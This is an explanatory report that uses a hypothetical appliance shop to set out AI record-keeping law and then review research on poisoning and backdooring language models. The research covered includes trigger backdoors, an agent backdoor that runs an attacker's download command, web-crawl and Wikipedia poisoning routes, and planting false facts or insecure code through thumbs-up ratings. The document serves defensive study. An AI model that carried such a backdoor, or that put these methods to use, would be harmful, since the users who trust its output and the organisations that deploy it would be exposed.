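| GDPR Article 30 | Most organisations that handle personal data | Purposes, types of people and data, recipients, transfers abroad and, where possible, deletion periods and security measures | May 25, 2018 |
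| AI Act Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No separate document, but they must manage the origin, collection and preparation of training and test data | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act Article 11 and Annex IV | The same providers | The system's design, its links to other software and, where relevant, the provenance of its training data | The same dates |
| AI Act Article 12 | The same providers | Automatic logs of events while the system runs | The same dates |
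| AI Act Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | A public summary of the content used for training | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |

The later dates for high-risk systems come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review. Systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring have until December 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

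The duty in Article 30 is the most likely to apply to the appliance shop, if it sells to people in the EU. As adopted, the article exempts only some organisations with fewer than 250 employees, and not those that regularly handle personal data, as an online shop does. The European Commission proposed a wider exemption in 2025, so a small shop should check the current text.

An Article 30 record would include the purpose of the customer database, the model supplier as a type of recipient and, where possible, the date for deleting orders. If the shop trains on conversations, it should list that purpose too. But the article doesn't require the shop to record which account the program uses to read orders, which documents each customer may see, or who approved the nightly script. The record could therefore satisfy Article 30 without listing the service account that can read everyone's orders.

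The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come closer to requiring a full record of what an application can access, but an assistant that answers questions about dishwashers would not normally count as high-risk. If the same company used a model to rank job applicants, Annex IV would require the company to describe how that system interacts with other software. The Act's separate rule on feedback loops would also apply if the system kept learning after release.

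Prediction Guard, an AI software vendor, says Article 12 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but that minimum is in Articles 19 and 26. It also points out that a customer whose logs are in a supplier's system doesn't control its own evidence. A company should make sure it can export its logs before it needs them for an investigation or changes supplier.

The public summary of training content helps with a different field, because the Commission's template requires a model provider to state whether it trained on data from users' interactions with its models or other services. The shop can use the summary to check whether its supplier uses such data in general, but not to confirm that one customer's conversation was left out, so it still needs a promise in its own contract.

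### Keeping the record current

Engineers often object that a record like this soon goes out of date, and there is evidence that tool servers change quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers that were publicly reachable over the internet. Of the 464 servers the researchers confirmed in one round, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later.

That rate is probably much higher than a typical company would see. Many of the servers were short-lived installations on shared hosting, and some of the missing ones may have been only temporarily offline. The study also left out servers that run on a user's own computer. But a company whose staff can connect any public server they find would struggle to maintain a list by hand, even if its own databases rarely changed.

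Alternatively, a script could generate the record every night from the assistant's live database rights, connector settings and file permissions. It would find the payroll files in the shared folder by the next morning, provided it checked the folder's contents as well as its settings. Engineers would also no longer have to copy information that a computer can collect more reliably.

However, permissions show only what the assistant can read, not what it should be able to read. If an engineer mistakenly gives the service account access to payment records, the script will add them to the list. Declared access will then match granted access, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. Permissions also don't show why the assistant needs the data, who approved its use, or what a supplier does with a prompt after receiving it.

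The shop should therefore automate only the lists of granted and used access. A named owner should write the declared list and approve changes to it, and a nightly script should report any differences between the lists. The declared list can be short, because it needs to change only when the assistant's purpose, data or suppliers change. For example, it might allow the assistant to read "the signed-in customer's own orders", which stays correct however many orders the shop receives.

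If the script sends 50 differences every morning and most are harmless, people will stop reading them. The shop can reduce the number by blocking new connectors until someone adds them to the declared list, and by giving each approval an expiry date. If nobody renews the assistant's access to the staff notes, the assistant loses it, and the owner finds out whether anyone needed it. For data the assistant uses only occasionally, such as the warranty register, the owner should check whether it still needs access before the permission expires. Otherwise, nobody may notice the access is gone until a product recall, when the assistant needs the register.

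## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

The appliance shop can use an access record to see what its assistant can read, but not whether someone tampered with the supplier's training text. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to train at least one simple behaviour into a model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which for a large model would mean writing an impractical amount.

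### How a model learns a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes documents in which a rare string of characters, the trigger, always comes just before the behaviour they want. Training makes the behaviour more probable after the trigger, much as it makes a model memorise a random order number. But the attacker's documents vary in everything except this pairing, so the model learns a rule it can apply in new contexts.

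The trigger seldom appears in ordinary text, so clean training data contains almost no examples of anything else following it. If the attacker chose a common word like "refund", thousands of clean documents would teach the model what normally comes next and outweigh the poisoned examples. A tester is also unlikely to type a rare trigger by chance, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

Poisoned data can train a model to produce gibberish, obey a request it should refuse, run a command, or reveal what is in its context. An attacker can plant this data in pretraining text, in fine-tuning examples, or in the ratings that a company uses for preference tuning.

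### Routes into a training set

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which software follows links and saves the pages it finds. Anyone can publish a page, but an attacker can't be sure a crawler will save it or a developer will keep it in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to remove much of that uncertainty.

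The first attack used domains whose owners had stopped paying for them. Many shared image datasets were only lists of web addresses, so everyone who used one had to download the images again. An attacker could buy the lapsed domains on a list and put different images at the same addresses. Controlling at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets in the study would have cost less than $60 a year. The researchers bought a few of the domains, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

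Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million, which made an image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

Publishing a hash of each file lets a downloader reject anything that has changed, and six of the datasets adopted this defence. It also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures. One dataset from 2018 still had 2.9 million images online in 2023, but 1.8 million of them no longer matched the originals.

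The second route was Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before the software reached it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after an editor removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and the estimate ignores the bans and rate limits an attacker would meet when editing on that scale. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding back each snapshot until editors have had time to correct it.

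### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a training set must contain for an attack to work. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. In each case they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They repeated every setup three times, for 72 models in all.

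Each poisoned document opened with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The lesson was to produce gibberish after the trigger. To check whether a model had learned it, the team compared its output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

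A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the next token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. In these tests, a rise of 50 or more meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all training tokens. If N is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length and T the total number of training tokens, then

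poisoning rate = N × L / T

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each model's training data that is, and how many documents an attacker would need to match the smallest model's share.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
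| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The 250 documents had about the same effect on the largest model as on the smallest, although they made up a much smaller share of its training data. In the smallest model, 100 documents failed even though they made up 0.0014% of the tokens, almost nine times the rate that succeeded in the largest model. The rate therefore did not decide the outcome, and for this behaviour, diluting the poison with more clean text is not a useful defence. One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

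Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different behaviour, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the stage that the appliance shop controls. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch language, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The shop therefore can't protect itself by adding more clean tickets. But the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings, and in the set of 1,000 it fell from 90 to 20 when the team made each training step change the weights more.

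### Later training can remove a backdoor

Customers rarely use a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor also has to survive later training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the same kind of training cut it to almost zero.

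These examples directly trained the model against the attacker's behaviour, though they didn't include the trigger. A developer can do the same for any behaviour it expects, such as helping with a dangerous request, but is less likely to have training examples that oppose a behaviour it hasn't thought of.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through a full training pipeline. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each one into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. They used only clean data in the later stages, which were fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The backdoor was a command that downloads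 a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the backdoor does at any time by rewriting the script, without touching the model again.

The researchers wrote two kinds of poisoned data. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary technical documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

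They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might type in an ordinary request. The file-path trigger worked as well with paths that weren't in the poisoned data as with paths that were.

The table gives the results for declarations when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the request as a success if at least one try contained the command. The last column gives the share of individual tries that contained the command. All figures are averages over three training runs.

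| Trigger | Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Finished agent | Finished agent, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
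| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective, probably because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format of the test. A developer who tested the 1.7-billion-weight model for the file-path backdoor before fine-tuning would have seen it in 2.9% of requests and could have wrongly concluded it was nearly harmless.

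Demonstrations did much worse. In the finished 4-billion-weight agent, they succeeded on 3.2% of requests with the file path and almost none with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying, which later chat training overwrites, while declarations teach something more like a belief, which chat training doesn't correct. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, the result is bad for defenders, because technical prose is harder to filter out than fake transcripts.

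The results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the three finished agents' scores ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Allowing 32 tries also makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command in 1.8% of single tries. If each try had independently had that chance, about 44% of requests (1 − 0.982³²) would have had at least one success. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of requests.

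The team ran the whole pipeline without poison as a baseline, and those models never produced the command. This was almost certain, because a clean model has never seen the attacker's web address. A better check is whether a poisoned model misbehaves without the trigger. The finished agents never did on a standard set of terminal tasks. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of tries.

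The researchers report no such check for the file path. The requests in that test asked the agent to set up systems, and the published example asks it to use a remote setup script. The rare-string test excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come partly from the type of request. Giving the agent the same setup requests with another company's name in the path would show whether it does.

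### Fewer documents, weaker results

At a rate of 0.1%, the training set held about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. The rare-string backdoor in the largest model was much weaker when Hu and colleagues used fewer. It succeeded on 20.0% of requests with 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500, in one training run each. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs across the three model sizes.

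This is compatible with the result of Souly and colleagues, because the behaviours were different. To produce gibberish, a model only has to abandon its normal predictions, whereas to run the attacker's command, it has to recall an exact web address, put it in a working command, and keep doing so after three further stages of training. The documents in the command experiment were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. But even with 2,500 documents, which held slightly more text than the gibberish set, the attack never succeeded on more than 1.4% of requests in a finished agent.

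The number of documents didn't predict success here either. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the finished agents succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of requests, from the smallest model to the largest. The poisoning rate fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01% across the same models, so it doesn't explain this pattern. With one run per model, chance could account for much of it. It would therefore be wrong to quote 250 as the number of documents needed for any harmful behaviour, or to treat some smaller number as safe.

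A low success rate can still matter because a single successful command can give an attacker control of a machine. At 1.8% per try, an agent that encountered the trigger 100 times would run the command about twice. This is a good reason to check what an agent does as well as what it learned. Even without finding the poison, a company can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, and require a person to confirm risky ones.

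### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker can change what a model tells everyone without using a trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced a tiny share of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet they did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing a model by its benchmark score would not have detected the problem.

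If poisoned data has no trigger, clean text on the same subject works against it, so an attacker would probably find it easier to change a model's answers about an obscure drug than about aspirin.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simpler bias survives later training. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and mixed them into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Then they checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

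The clean version of the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. Poisoning 0.1% of training tokens raised this to 71.5%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. Ordinary instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, leaving 54.0% and 53.6% respectively, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. The remaining differences could be due to chance, because the test used only 20 question pairs for each pair of companies.

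In this experiment, the larger models kept less of the poison's effect after tuning, whereas the command backdoor was strongest in the largest model. A larger model is therefore not always easier to poison permanently. The two experiments differed in behaviour, poison and later training, so it's unclear which of these caused the opposite trends.

### When reading the data is not enough

Some data can teach a model things that its text doesn't show, so a careful reader who might notice gibberish or a strange claim about a drug could miss them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the trait too.

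The trait passed from one model to the other when both came from the same starting model, and generally not when they came from different ones. The risk therefore applies mainly to companies that train a model on the output of a closely related model. If the appliance shop fine-tuned its assistant on replies written by another version of the same model, the assistant could pick up a trait that no reviewer would see in the replies.

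An attacker may also be able to hide a backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned to respond to a specific prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that prompt would find nothing. Provenance records help more in such cases. If a company knows which person or model produced each example, it can exclude a source without spotting the problem in the text.

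### From the laboratory to a commercial model

In both backdoor studies, the researchers put their poison straight into the training set. A real attacker would have to get it through a crawler and the developer's filters first. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for comments on web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. In archived copies of those pages, they replaced the real comments with their own and ran the result through the text extraction and filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed every filter:

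0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is about twice the share of Dolma 3 documents that come from Wikipedia. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. But he could easily skip pages that don't take comments, and would then need about 6,300 successful posts. The real number would be higher, since some sites block automated posting and moderators delete spam.

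Even so, 250 such pages might not be enough. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that a short comment affects a model as much as a long document does.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. So the gibberish attack, which has the best evidence of working with a small number of documents, may also be one of the easiest to filter out. The declarations about the attacker's command read like normal technical writing and might be harder to filter out, but Hu and colleagues added them to an already filtered corpus.

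The models tested were also far smaller than frontier models. The 250-document result covers models of up to 13 billion weights, and the command backdoor covers models of up to 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with size in their main experiment, but this is a long extrapolation from only three sizes. Commercial developers also often add a training phase with higher-quality data after pretraining, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

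None of these studies followed a planted page from a live website into a commercial model. This would require posting poisoned data on other people's sites and could harm their users, so Graf and colleagues used archived copies.

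## Can ordinary users poison a model through their ratings?

An attacker who wants to plant a page in a model's pretraining text has to get it past a crawler and the developer's filters. If the appliance shop trains its assistant on customers' ratings, he can avoid both by clicking the thumbs-up button under the assistant's replies. In experiments on small models, simulated attackers who could only write prompts and rate answers changed which of two statements a model chose and got it to write insecure code. They mostly failed to make it state a false claim when asked an open question.

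### From a click to a training example

The shop's log stores each rating with the prompt and the answer. To turn these records into training data, a script labels each answer desirable or undesirable. According to *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the simplest approach for star ratings is to label every answer rated above a threshold desirable and give extreme ratings more weight.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is a training method that learns from these labels. Let x be a prompt and y an answer that someone rated. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, where θ stands for the model's weights. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, made before this training began, gives it. KTO first measures how much more likely the answer has become:

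r(x, y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It compares this with z₀, which is the average of the same quantity over all the answers the model would now give to x. This average, called the KL divergence, shows how far the model has drifted in general. Each rated answer then gets a value v:

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)) after a thumbs-up

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r(x, y))) after a thumbs-down

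The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β controls how quickly the value levels off as the answer becomes more or less likely. λ_D and λ_U are the weights the company gives to desirable and undesirable answers. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss,

L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

where E is the average over D, the set of rated answers, and λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label.

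Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r and z₀ are both 0. With both weights set to 1, every example has a loss of 0.5. If an answer with a thumbs-up becomes ten times as likely, r rises to about 2.3. With β = 0.1 and z₀ still near 0, the loss for that example falls to about 0.44.

DPO (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs comparisons instead of single ratings. The company has the model write two answers to the same prompt and asks someone to choose. If y_w is the answer that person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the loss is

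L_DPO = −E[log σ(β × r(x, y_w) − β × r(x, y_l))]

The other symbols mean the same as in KTO, except that E now averages over comparisons and β controls how far the model may move from its frozen copy. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a model can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

KTO suits the shop's thumbs buttons better than DPO because each click rates a single answer. To use DPO, the shop would have to show customers two answers side by side, or find a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on different answers to the same prompt.

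The weights in KTO can also magnify an attacker's ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the rarer label more weight. If the shop has 1,000 thumbs-up ratings and 10,000 thumbs-down, their rule would make each thumbs-up count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. An attacker who supplied 100 of the thumbs-up ratings would contribute 0.9% of all ratings but 5% to 6% of the total weight.

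### What the attacker controls

Studies of poisoned ratings assume attackers with very different powers:

| Attacker | Prompt | Answers | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds or edits comparisons | Chooses or changes it | Writes at least one | Chooses it | A contributor to a public dataset |
| Flips labels | Cannot change it | Cannot change them | Reverses some of them | A dishonest paid rater |
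| Rates answers in a chat | Writes it | Can only ask the model for them | Chooses it | A customer of the appliance shop |

Early work gave the attacker the most control. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to two public datasets so that a model would praise or criticise one of six subjects, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. Another language model wrote the attacker's answers, which closely resembled the originals except that they mentioned the subject.

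The smaller dataset combined 2,000 poisoned comparisons with about 44,000 real ones. A reward model trained on the clean data scored the attacker's answer above the best original answer 22.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% after poisoning. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 71.8%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the attack.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then used this reward model to train a main model. The main model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. In most of their experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the model mentioned the subject in the way the attacker wanted.

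The larger poisoned dataset was based on votes from Reddit, and 3,500 added comparisons made up 1% of the total. Reddit users already supply training data by voting, but unlike customers of the appliance shop, they can also write the answers that others vote on.

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models against an attacker who could edit answers, swap labels and add a trigger to the prompt. In one test, they poisoned 3% of a dataset so that the trigger would make a model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. They trained with DPO and measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the subject than a clean model did.

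The average increase across the four subjects ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. The increase could also vary widely between subjects for the same model. For Llama-2-7b, it was 95.9 points for Trump and 4.3 for Tesla. Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 31.0 points with 7 billion weights, 78.3 with 14 billion and 54.0 with 32 billion.

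These results show that poisoned comparisons can change a model, but nearly all of the poison was text that the attacker wrote or edited. They don't show what someone could do if they could only chat with the model and rate its responses.

### Why a rater seemed harmless

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why developers saw little danger in ordinary users' ratings. First, one person's ratings are a tiny share of the total. Second, developers thought preference tuning changed a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, but not what it knows. Third, the model writes the answers and users can reward only what it has already said, so they seem unable to teach it anything new.

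The dilution argument is weakest for subjects that few people ask about. Thousands of ratings of recipes and cover letters don't contradict a claim about an obscure repair firm. This may also help explain why the number of poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments mattered more than their share of the training data.

Honest ratings protect a model better when they cover the same question the attacker rated. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if raters disagree about two answers to one prompt, a KTO update favours the answer most of them preferred, provided that λ_D and λ_U are equal. This protects popular questions, where honest customers outnumber the attacker, but not questions that only the attacker has rated.

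With DPO, the original model's probabilities can matter more than which answer most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and β is 0.1. The model that minimizes DPO's loss will still give B more often than A if the original model gave B more than about 58 times as often, because (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58. An attacker who narrowly outvoted the honest raters could still fail if the original model was far less likely to give the attacker's preferred answer than the alternative.

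### Getting the model to write the poison

Hillel and colleagues found a way around the third obstacle. The attacker writes a normal answer and a false one into his prompt and asks the model to give one of them at random. This lets him supply the wording of the answers he rates, even though the model generates them. He clicks thumbs-up when the model gives the false answer and can click thumbs-down when it gives the normal one.

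The random choice is important. If he told the model to repeat the false sentence, it would almost always obey, and training would have little left to change. If he waited for the model to produce the sentence unprompted, he might wait forever. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, let p be the probability of the false one. The push from one thumbs-up is proportional to 1 − p, and he gets the chance to give it in a share p of his attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

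p × (1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5. At 0.01 or 0.99, it is only about a twenty-fifth as large.

The model and its frozen copy are identical when training starts, so r starts at exactly zero for every prompt. Hillel and colleagues partly credit the attack's success to prompts for which r starts near zero, but that doesn't distinguish those prompts from any others. How much the model has left to learn seems a better explanation.

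The attacker can add the question he cares about to the end of the prompt, hoping the model will learn to link the false answer with that question as well as with the random-choice game. The researchers also tried the prompt on GPT-5, which gave a fairly even mix of the two answers, so a more capable model will play the game too. They did not train GPT-5 on the results.

### The experiment

Most training runs used 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and represented ratings from honest users. The researchers trained mainly with KTO. Their main results are for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and they checked these results on Qwen 2.5-7B.

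If the model gave the false answer half the time, a real attacker would need at most about 400 attempts to collect 200 thumbs-up ratings. One person could manage that, but the number would rise to about 4,000 if the company trained on only a tenth of its rated conversations.

The team used a script, rather than people in a chat window, to combine prepared prompts and answers and assign the ratings. This imitates the attack reasonably well, since the team tested separately whether models would give the false answers, but it leaves out everything a company does between receiving a rating and training on it.

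The team tried to teach the model that invented animals called the wag and the drizzle exist. They also tried to teach it false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in a single day, and a habit of writing code that doesn't check a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper impersonate the site.

To find an upper limit on the attack's effect, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, so that he could pair a plain question with a false answer and mark it as good. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. These results are good evidence that preference tuning can change more than style.

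### Multiple-choice results

With only prompts and ratings, the attacker had a smaller but still large effect. The rate at which the model chose the false statement about the invented animal rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the set-up. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 80.7%. When the researchers diluted 100 poisoned examples with ordinary ones at a ratio of 1 to 100, the rate was still about 73%.

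The last figure is the strongest evidence against relying on dilution. But the ordinary examples came from a general collection and probably contained little about that day's invented headlines. If thousands of customers had rated honest answers to the same questions, the attack might have been much less effective.

The test also makes the attack look stronger than it is. Each factual question offered two statements, so random choice would score 50%. The rise from 5% to 51% is a real change, because the model stopped rejecting the false statement, but it doesn't show that the model learned to treat that statement as true. The 80.7% for financial news is more convincing.

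The questions also resembled the training prompts, since both asked the model to pick between a true and a false statement. It may have learned mainly which statement to pick when someone offers both. Some of the test statements came from a file the researchers used for training, so the model could have recognised the wording.

The researchers also used a high learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the multiple-choice tests it was 0.0001, 20 times the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO (0.000005). Larger steps made poisoning much easier in the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and may have done so here, so a company that uses a lower rate would need to run its own test.

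### Open-ended results

Customers usually ask a chatbot open questions rather than giving it two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what a wag is, the attempt to plant false facts mostly failed. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of answers contained the falsehood.

The attacker with direct access had reached 93%, so a 7-billion-parameter model can learn these facts from preference tuning. The difficulty is getting the model to apply what it learns in the random-choice game to a plain question. Varying the game's wording helped by only about 2.5%. For false facts, the old assumption that what a model learns from unusual prompts won't affect its answers to ordinary ones was mostly right.

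By contrast, insecure code appeared in 60% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues don't establish why. One plausible reason is that the model could already write both versions of the code, which differ in a single setting, whereas stating a new fact requires a whole sentence it would otherwise never write. If that is right, ratings are most dangerous where a small change to an otherwise normal answer does harm, such as a weaker password setting or the choice of one supplier over another.

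The code result is also narrow, because the researchers tested only one vulnerability. Their published example is a request for code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange. They don't show that the attack would work for flaws that take several lines of code or depend on the rest of a program.

GPT-4o scored the open answers, giving 70% of the weight to explicit repetition of the false claim and 30% to subtler signs of influence. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored 0.4 or above, so subtle signs alone were never enough. For code, the researchers also checked directly for the insecure setting. They report that GPT-4o's judgments matched human judgments on every answer reviewed, though they had used earlier disagreements to improve its instructions.

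The researchers trained the models for the open-ended tests differently, with a learning rate a fifth as high and three passes through the data, to stop them from collapsing. The two sets of results therefore come from different trained models. A model that scored 80.7% in multiple choice might not have written usable text, and TinyMMLU wouldn't reveal this because it is also multiple choice.

### Weak results with DPO

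When Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack with DPO, it reached 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They call this comparable to KTO and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method. The open-answer figure is in line with KTO's poor results on facts, but the multiple-choice figure is far below KTO's 51%. Their data is at least as consistent with the choice of method mattering a great deal.

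*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested direct preference optimization (DPO) with 10% of the comparisons poisoned to make a model speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to new prompts.

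The paper suggests that DPO's use of relative preferences may be the cause. A model can rank the poisoned answer above the alternative and still rarely write it. In this experiment the attacker supplied the answers, so it isn't a replication of *LLM Hypnosis*. But if an attacker with that much control gets 7%, it is unsurprising that one who can only rate answers gets 5%.

DPO isn't safe in general. Fu and colleagues used it too, and some of their models mentioned the attacker's subject in most answers. Their trigger was a fixed sentence at the end of the prompt, which a model can probably recognise more easily than a broad subject like AI. Their attacker also wrote the subject's name into the preferred answers.

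### What this means for a commercial assistant

Hillel and colleagues could not test a commercial feedback pipeline. They say that providers may already filter out this kind of attack, and that they contacted the major providers about it. Their study shows that ratings can poison a 7-billion-parameter model when no defenses are in place, but it does not estimate how often the attack would work against ChatGPT or a similar product.

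The false answer appears in the attacker's own prompt, so a company could use a script to drop any rated answer that copies a long passage from the user's message. This would also drop some honest examples, such as proofreading, where most of the answer is supposed to match the message. The code attack would be harder to catch this way, since the prompt only needs to name a setting and the model writes the rest.

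A check for wrong ratings might miss the attack. The user asked the model to choose randomly between two sentences, the model did, and the user gave it a thumbs-up. That is a reasonable rating of how well the model followed instructions. It becomes harmful only because training may apply it to a different question.

Hillel and colleagues did not test RLHF with a separate reward model, so it is also unknown whether their result holds for that training method. For a false fact to spread this way, the reward model would have to favour it, and the main model would have to write it at least occasionally to be rewarded, which might never happen if the fact is about an invented animal.

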